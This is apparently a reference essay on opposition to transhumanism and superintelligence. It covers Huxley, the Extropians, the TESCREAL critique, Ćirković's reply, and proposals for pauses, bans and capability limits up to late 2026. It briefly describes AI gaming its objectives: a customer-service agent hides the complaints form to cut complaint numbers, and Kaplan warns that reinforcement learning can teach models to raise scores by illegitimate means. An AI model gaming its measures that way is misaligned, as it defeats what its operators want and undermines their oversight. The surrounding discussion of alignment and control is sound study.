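# Opposition to transhumanism and to superintelligence in the AI debate

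## Transhumanism, superintelligence and the background to the dispute

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing, disease and present intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A person can want one without the other, though the two ideas have a good deal of shared history and involve many of the same people. Most of the public argument about superintelligence is about safety, above all whether its builders could keep control of it. Some critics, however, oppose superintelligence itself, the remaking of human beings, or both, and would still object if engineers showed that the technology was safe.

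### Huxley's essay and the Transhumanist Declaration

Historians usually credit the word "transhumanism" to the British biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO. In *Transhumanism*, Huxley (1957, reprinted 2015) described evolution as a process that had become conscious of itself in human beings. He thought humanity now steers that process and cannot refuse to, like a man who finds himself managing director of a vast business. In his view, humanity's task is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. Huxley believed that the species could transcend itself as a whole, and he called this belief transhumanism, or "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

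Huxley wrote hardly anything about technology in the essay. He wanted better education, towns that were not ugly, techniques of spiritual experience that people could learn much as they learn tennis, and a population policy that aimed at the "quality of people, not mere quantity". That phrase has a background in eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who had children. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Transhumanism*, describes Huxley as a biologist with eugenicist visions of a scientific utopia. In the United States, the authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) in *A history of transhumanist thought*. Transhumanists and their opponents both condemn those programmes and argue about enhancement with them in mind.

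Four decades after Huxley, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the movement's own beliefs. It looked forward to overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. The current text, which the board of Humanity+, the main transhumanist association, adopted in March 2009, has eight points. The last supports wide personal choice over life extension, memory drugs, reproductive technology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The declaration also calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential) and includes the well-being of future artificial minds among its concerns.

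An earlier wording, from 2002, was blunter about bans. In that text, which appears as an appendix to the original journal printing of Bostrom's history, transhumanists argued that people are more likely to benefit from new technology by being open to it than by trying to "ban or prohibit it". They added that it would be tragic if technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions kept humanity from the benefits, or if advanced technology led to the extinction of intelligent life. The 2009 revision dropped the line against bans and gave more space to the risks.

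### The terms

Therapy restores a person's capacities, and enhancement raises them above the normal human range. Growth hormone, the usual example, is therapy for a child with a diagnosed deficiency but enhancement for a child with normal hormone levels. Whether a technology counts as an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025). The distinction is not always clear, since nearly everyone accepts vaccines as ordinary medicine even though they can raise a healthy person's resistance above the normal range. Radical enhancement raises a capacity far beyond anything humans have had, for example by extending healthy lifespan to several centuries.

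Someone who underwent radical enhancement would be a posthuman. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three "general central capacities", which are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion, to a degree that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine celebrating a 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever, and chatting with friends in a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. The movement's FAQ, written by volunteers and now on Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, also applies the word to wholly synthetic artificial intelligences. A narrower usage, which limits it to beings that descend or develop from humans, is more convenient here because many people fear such machines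 but do not object to enhanced humans.

Mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, is one way a human might become posthuman. In Bostrom's description, technicians would first scan a brain in great detail, for instance by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, add a computational model for each type of neuron, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, the mind would continue as software, with its memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived the procedure.

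An upload could also be a kind of superintelligence. In the FAQ, Humanity+ distinguishes a weak form, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form, which is also better in quality. An upload running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would have a thousand times as many thoughts in the same period. But speeding up a dog's brain would never yield a human intellect, and some thoughts may be as far beyond human brains as human thoughts are beyond a dog's. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because people still outdo it at everything else. A system that surpassed the best mathematicians, diplomats and novelists would come closer.

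Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people actually want from it. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to reduce the number of complaints, and the agent learns to hide the complaints form. The agent has lowered the number without doing what the company wanted. In a weak system this is a nuisance that someone can fix, but the worry is that nobody would be able to fix it in a superintelligent one.

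### How the two subjects joined

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument about superintelligence in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

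Transhumanists were among the first to treat this as a practical matter. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in California in 1992, under principles that included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". The institute's email list became the place where people argued about uploading, nanotechnology and thinking machines, years before most of these ideas reached academic journals. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more respectable. Much of this history comes from Bostrom, a participant who was not neutral, but Farman, a critic, gives the same outline.

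Both the enthusiasm for superintelligence and much of the alarm about it came from these circles. Ray Kurzweil, whom later transhumanists claim as one of their own, brought the hopeful view to a mass readership in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who helped edit the FAQ, at first wanted to hasten superintelligence. He then worked on how to build a "friendly" one, arguing that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would have deadly side effects, and later became the best-known voice warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002 and ranked superintelligence high on his list of such risks. The FAQ outlined early versions of what people now call alignment and safety cases. It said that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and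 that its builders should have to make a strong case, before switching it on, that doing so was safer than the alternatives.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed defining transhumanism as the prediction that new technologies would probably change the world so much within a century or two that our descendants would in many ways no longer be human. In late 1998 he noticed that the list lacked people who believed this prediction and thought it terrible, and he asked where they were. One of his guesses was that such people preferred to ignore the future and think about today. Another was that those who would hate the change persuade themselves, through wishful thinking, that it isn't likely.

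Later critics have emphasized this common ancestry. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres traces both AI "boosters and doomers" to a bundle of ideologies that begins with transhumanism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue, in the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the same bundle explains much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that the label explains anything.

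### Opposition from 1863 to 2026

Opposition to superior machines is much older than the transhumanist movement. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English settler who signed himself "Cellarius". The letter applied the theory of evolution to machines. Butler wrote that they develop from one another as species do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection, and that watches may one day replace clocks entirely. He concluded that humans were building their own successors. He expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they might well be better off, since the machines would need them as breeders and nurses. Even so, he called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He argued that if this was impossible, human servitude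 had already begun.

Butler meant his letter as a joke, although it can look like the first manifesto against AI. He reused the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and in a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun".

For most of the next century, the theme appeared mainly in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", robot workers destroy their human makers. In *Brave New World* (1932), by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, rulers breed and drug their subjects into contentment. Opponents of human redesign still cite the novel first.

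Around 2000 the argument moved into politics and the universities. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in *Wired* magazine that humanity should give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of where they would lead. Most of that decade's dispute, though, was about biology, and it was between transhumanists and writers whom *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls bioconservatives. Bioconservatives hold that some or all human enhancement should be rejected because it threatens something valuable in human nature or society. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared for human dignity, while Francis Fukuyama, a member of the council, was concerned about equal rights. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues wanted inheritable genetic modification to count as a crime against humanity.

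Unlike ordinary critics of new medicine, these critics were, as Bostrom observes, more troubled that the technology might succeed than that it might fail. Bostrom later sorted the objections to posthumanity into levels. At the bottom are claims that it can't be done, or that it would be too expensive or dangerous. Next are fears about its effects on society, such as inequality or conflict between humans and posthumans. At the top are claims that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that, even if they were better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans. A safe and cheap technology would answer only the lower objections.

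The AI campaigns began in earnest in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Protest groups such as PauseAI formed soon afterwards. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Campaigning has continued through 2026. Most campaigners name conditions under which superintelligence could be built, but some want it never to be built.

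### AI in December 2026

Several companies are now trying to build superintelligence. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code, but they still fall short of superintelligence. OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's goal. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the charter's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a company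 called Safe Superintelligence, which announced at its founding that it would make nothing else.

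## Four separate objections and who combines them

Someone who hears about these companies' plans and recoils could be objecting to several different things. Four claims come up repeatedly, and writers on all sides tend to run them together:

- Nobody should radically alter human beings.
- Nobody should build superintelligence.
- Nothing should replace humanity.
- The long-run future should stay recognisably human.

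None of these objections entails any of the others. A doctor might refuse to edit embryos for genius but welcome a superintelligent machine that cured cancer without making patients more intelligent. Yudkowsky's position is nearly the reverse. He believes that anyone who built such a machine with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, so, as Brennan reports, he wants an indefinite pause in AI research. But he does not object to posthumans, and he and his colleague Nate Soares have suggested making people more intelligent instead of building the machines.

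The investor Peter Thiel wants humans to be able to alter themselves radically and also, it seems, wants humanity to survive. In a June 2025 *New York Times* interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then answered yes. Torres (2025) reproduces the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Thiel added that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He was less drawn to uploading, because he would rather keep his body than have a program simulate him.

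Replacement and the loss of a recognisably human future can each happen without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose that in ten thousand years a billion ordinary people farm, marry and quarrel on Earth, while minds the size of planets occupy the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would not have been replaced, but most of what was going on would be unrecognisable to us. Or suppose that humans have died out and left behind robots that tell jokes, envy their neighbours and bury their dead. That world would be recognisably human without any humans in it. Replacement also doesn't require superintelligent AI, since enhanced people could replace ordinary ones over a few centuries by having all the children. And someone who wants a recognisably human future could accept a good deal of radical enhancement, since a person who lived for six hundred years might still fall in love and hold grudges.

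Critics of transhumanism differ on AI as well. Adam Becker, a science journalist, attacks transhumanism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Ćirković's very hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026), Becker calls superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy and asks for 1950s tax rates and heavy regulation of Silicon Valley. Senator Josh Hawley, who denounced transhumanism in a 2025 speech, has also asked for laws on AI companies. Gebru objects to both transhumanism and building AGI, but not because she expects machines to kill everyone. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 open letter, she and three co-authors replied that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harm that AI companies were already doing. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, is more suspicious, treating the industry's warnings of extinction as cover for reactionary aims.

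Other people would accept or welcome the replacement of humans by AI. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After ...". Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

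The table shows where five of these people stand. A dash means that the person's case does not turn on the question.

| | Radical alteration of humans | Building superintelligence | Replacement of humanity | A future no longer recognisably human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: transhumanist who opposes superintelligence | Accepts | Opposes, given present knowledge | Opposes, if misaligned AI does it | Accepts |
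| Becker: critic of transhumanism who asks for regulation | Opposes | Thinks it impossible, wants regulation | – | Opposes an immortal future in space |
| Gebru: critic of both who doubts the extinction forecasts | Opposes | Opposes | – | Opposes the posthuman utopia |
| Faggella: successionist | – | Accepts, if the successor is worthy | Accepts | Accepts |
| Thiel: transhumanist who rejects successionism | Wants it | Accepts | Opposes, after hesitating | Accepts |

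Factual beliefs can still connect the claims. Anyone who objects to replacement and is sure that a superintelligence would replace humanity has a reason not to build one. Torres comes close to holding all four claims, partly because of the belief that ordinary humans probably would not last long in a world run by posthumans.

### The TESCREAL argument

Another way to connect the objections is through the people building AI. On this view, the AI race is a transhumanist project, so anyone who rejects transhumanism should reject the race too. Gebru and Torres made this case in "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", published in *First Monday* in April 2024.

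The letters in TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism, and adherents of both look forward to settling space and to many kinds of posthuman mind. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) reports being an active member of this movement from 2009 to 2019 and being in talks in October 2026 with about fifteen academics and activists to found an institute against it.

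The 2024 argument has roughly five premises:

1. The seven ideologies form one tradition, with common ancestors, overlapping membership and a common hope for a posthuman future.
2. This tradition supplies much of the motive for building AGI.
3. It has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI.
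4. As a result, their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders to evade accountability.
5. Nobody can properly test a system for safety if it has no defined use.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work on systems with defined tasks.

There is good evidence for a common tradition. Bostrom's career alone links organised transhumanism to the study of existential risk, on which longtermists rely. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to eugenics and the nineteenth-century Russian Cosmists.

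There is also good evidence that the tradition helped start the race. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky had been warning of the dangers for years before OpenAI began, so his influence on its founders does not mean he agreed with them.

The step from eugenics to today's harms is the weakest. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, claims that the old attitudes persist in the movement and cause it to produce harmful systems. Some people in these circles have certainly held racist views. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' list in 1996 and apologised for it in January 2023. But a system can discriminate even when its developers have no eugenicist beliefs. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that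 it marked down women's CVs. It had learned to do so from a decade of applications that came mostly from men, and nobody at Amazon was using it to pursue transhumanist goals. To show that ideology causes the harm, one would have to find that products from laboratories strongly influenced by these ideas are more harmful than those from companies that never heard of them.

The premise about testing doesn't depend on history. An engineer can test a brake because she knows what it is for and what loads it will meet. Gebru and Torres think a system with "undefined" applications offers no such starting point. If they are right, this counts equally against an AGI company whose founders had never read about transhumanism. Developers do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't list every use in advance, so the difficulty is real. However, it is a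 difficulty about safety, and someone could accept it without objecting to posthumans.

### The objections and Torres's answers

The obvious objection is that an idea's origin doesn't settle its merit. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and gave statisticians the idea of regression, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination in lending and hiring. Few people would say they should stop because of Galton's eugenics. Likewise, if AGI would cure diseases and harm no one, it would be odd to refuse it because Julian Huxley had bad views about population.

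Torres's argument about what the builders want is better than the one about ancestry, and Torres has pressed it harder in 2026. The companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, answers that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would almost certainly end the biological species too, because the worldview's aim is a civilisation of trillions of digital posthumans, most of them living in virtual worlds run on planet-sized computers. Builders' aims do affect what their machines will do, so people have good reason to ask what builders want.

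This argument requires that the people in charge actually have the aim, and the evidence on that is mixed. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that AI might greatly lengthen human life and perhaps make it possible to raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology. Amodei added that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres takes transcendence to be the goal and the risks to be obstacles to it. But someone who thought these things possible and wasn't sure he liked them would also write what Amodei wrote. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out, and infers that outcome from what a posthuman world would be like.

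Even if Torres is right about these builders, the argument applies only to them. It would not apply to a government laboratory whose staff were fond of human beings as they are and wanted a superintelligence only to run hospitals and power stations. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence therefore needs a further reason.

Another objection is that profit and state rivalry also drive the race. Torres partly agrees, but says the companies began as attempts to realise the vision and that profit became significant only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. This account fits OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in 2015, and it fits DeepMind reasonably well. But Torres overstates the case in claiming that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement. Meta was a social network with an advertising business long before it had a superintelligence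 division, and DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund.

Governments have their own motives for pursuing advanced AI. In 2017 China's State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Extropians had no obvious influence on either the Chinese goal or the American recommendation.

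None of this refutes Torres's account of how the race began, but it affects how opponents should try to stop it. A campaign that discredited transhumanism but did nothing about money or rivalry would probably not end the race. Even if every laboratory employee gave up the ideology, shareholders would still want returns and defence ministries would still worry about each other.

Brennan objects to the label itself. Torres and Gebru apply it both to Yudkowsky and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths from sickness and hunger. Brennan allows that the two men share some assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. In the same way, a medieval peasant looking at American politics would correctly notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about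 voting and free speech. But Brennan argues that Torres wrongly attributes the premises behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Sirius, a writer with long ties to the transhumanist scene, expressed a similar doubt in an interview with Torres, asking whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

Torres has replied that the label does not cover everyone who identifies with one or more of the seven ideologies. For example, it excludes an effective altruist who works only on global poverty or animal welfare. Globaia's digest of the paper includes a similar caveat and adds that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. More recently, Torres has defined a TESCREAList as someone who accepts the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. Torres thinks that people like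 Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree over means. On DAIR's page, Torres says that effective altruists and effective accelerationists (who want to build AI as fast as possible) have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

Whether that is a good answer depends on which of the four claims is at issue. The label is useful if the question is whether the far future should stay recognisably human, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen are on one side and Torres is on the other. Brennan comes close to this view, concluding that the whole dispute between Torres and the TESCREALists is about what utopia should look like. But Yudkowsky and Torres could vote for the same law on whether anyone should build superintelligence now, since Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause and Torres, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Torres instead treats the safety campaigners as part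 of the problem, and in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) attributes the publicity around one researcher's resignation from Anthropic to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks". This is a strange way to treat people who also want to stop superintelligence from being built now, although Torres has a reason to be suspicious, since a pause that ended in an aligned superintelligence and a posthuman civilisation would only postpone what Torres fears.

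### Ćirković's defence of transhumanists

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied in 2026 to Becker's book and to *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch. Ćirković does not discuss Torres, Gebru or their acronym, but Kirsch's charge closely resembles theirs. Kirsch groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who would be glad to see humans gone, and describes both as working towards a world without us.

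Ćirković answers that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He cites no survey, and the quotations from famous people that Torres collects can't show what most transhumanists think either. Ćirković argues mainly from evolution, in which new forms need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria found more places to live after cells with nuclei appeared, and birds prospered alongside mammals, often in the same ecosystems.

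These examples show that replacement isn't inevitable, which is all Ćirković strictly needs against Kirsch, but they are less reassuring about how likely it is. Once the air filled with oxygen, many of the microbes that couldn't tolerate it survived only in places like mud and, later, animals' guts. Close competitors may do worse than distant ones, since several human species were alive a hundred thousand years ago and only ours is left. Ćirković also weakens his case by quoting Hanson with approval. Hanson argues that human-level AIs would be our descendants, and that natural selection doesn't favour people who put their own generation ahead of later ones. That may be a reason not to fear AI, but it would apply just as well if the AIs replaced us.

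Ćirković and Torres disagree partly about what counts as human extinction. Ćirković uses "disappear" to mean vanish without trace, which excludes a change into posthumans who keep all human values and knowledge and add to them. Torres counts the loss of the biological species as extinction, whatever its successors remember. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the year 3000 and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. They would also disagree about whether it mattered, and a better definition would not resolve that.

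Ćirković argues that Becker contradicts himself by saying that superintelligent AI is impossible while demanding massive regulation to stop companies from developing it. He compares superintelligence to vampires and witches, which would be worth insuring against if they existed, but they don't, so nobody should worry about them. Ćirković has a point if the only purpose of the regulation is to prevent superintelligence. But people can do harm in pursuit of something that doesn't exist, as witch hunters did when they killed tens of thousands. A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing an impossible machine can still do a lot of damage to workers, power grids and politics, and a sceptic about superintelligence can consistently want laws against that.

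## Conditional pauses and permanent opposition compared

People who want laws against superintelligence do not all want the same law. Newspapers tend to call every proposal a "ban", but a ban that ends when engineers solve a problem is very different from one that nobody ever means to lift. Four policies come up in the debate:

| Policy | What would end it | Who judges | Who has to prove something |
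|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | A date | Nobody needs to | Anyone who wants to extend it |
| Conditional prohibition | Stated conditions, once somebody has met them | Whoever the text names, if it names anyone | Those who want to build |
| Indefinite ban that names no conditions | A later decision to repeal it, for whatever reason | The legislature, or the countries in the treaty | Those who want repeal, with no set standard to meet |
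| Permanent ban | Nothing | Nobody, since no evidence would count | Nobody, since no proof would be enough |

A town council might close a bridge for six months, until an engineer certifies the repairs, or until further notice. It might also close the bridge permanently because residents don't want a road there, in which case certifying the repairs wouldn't reopen it.

Indefinite and permanent bans are hard to tell apart in law, because a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. Their supporters differ in what they would accept as a reason for repeal. Someone who backs an indefinite ban may not have thought about when to lift it, while someone who backs a permanent ban has decided against ever lifting it. Unconditional opposition here means the second position.

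"Conditional" can also describe how a pause starts. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which development would pause when AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. Companies could keep building until then, so the burden of proof would fall on the people who wanted to stop them. A conditional prohibition puts that burden on the companies. When nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, development would therefore continue under the treaty but not under the prohibition.

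### What campaigners have asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 came closest to a fixed-term pause. It called for a halt of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,700 people signed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The words "at least" left the end date open, and the signatories added that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Still, a laboratory that stopped in April 2023 and started again in November would have done what they asked, but no leading laboratory stopped.

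The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter was deeply flawed and did not sign it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that people have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He did sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, the same day as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

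The statement calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on developers, but the institute did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. It also did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public has to agree, or whether the public would do so through polls, a referendum or parliament. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness is fine for a statement of principle, and he reads the statement as not restricting ordinary AI.

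The statement now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories listed in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also include five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Many of the same people signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) the following March, along with 313 organisations. Its clause on superintelligence has the same two conditions as the October statement, but its demands about who should be in charge are unconditional. It calls human control "non-negotiable" and says that governments must not give AI systems legal personhood and that nobody should design a system that would deserve it. The preamble also objects in passing to transhumanism and successionism, condemning "an influential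 fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself".

The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed only the declaration's "spirit" and added its own statement about work as an essential part of human dignity, a concern that no safety test would address.

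The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares, has set out how a treaty could impose a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the calculations chips perform) and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the limit would rule out training another like it. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these let developers achieve more with the same chips.

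Unlike the October statement, this proposal would create a body, the Executive Council, to govern the agreement and judge when the halt can end. Its first members would be the United States and China. The MIRI team chose a small body so that it could change the rules quickly. But the team describes the end of the halt in terms of safety, and ordinary people would have a say only through their governments.

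A draft treaty accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its first article, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces, binds each country not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. The article sets no condition for lifting the ban, so on its own the ban is indefinite. Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting such a ban are conditional, however, because he objects to building superintelligence with present knowledge.

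PauseAI demands a conditional prohibition, rather than the break of some months that its name suggests. PauseAI (2024) wants nobody to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to make such systems safe and "keep them under democratic control", and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* extends this to a global halt on frontier development. That would restrict developers immediately, because today's public models are far more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the October statement applies only to superintelligence. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group's position is that nobody should build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control, and "unless" allows for the possibility that they never will.

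Stop AI, a civil-disobedience group that barricades the entrances of AI companies, wants a permanent ban and wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4. A new US agency would enforce the ban. Its members would have to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, so they would have decided that question before looking at any evidence.

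In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines two of the policies, an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He defined superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". He had not published the bill's full text when he announced it, but if it uses that definition, the ban would not cover a superintelligence that people could control.

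### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. It proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. In a post the same day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety increases and "as human capabilities grow".

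This amounts to a series of conditional prohibitions, each of which would end when a developer met a test. For the first limit, the test OpenAI wants is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. It would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal is much vaguer about who would judge. Altman thinks society must decide how much smarter than people AI may become. But *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It adds that the perplexity figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check.

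In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since a limit that moves only when a developer provides evidence is still a limit. But somebody must be able to refuse to move it, and Downes is close to right if each company measures its own models and accepts its own evidence.

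Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability now comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems.

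The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports some of Kaplan's numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, at about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, and scores 137. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek a higher score by illegitimate means.

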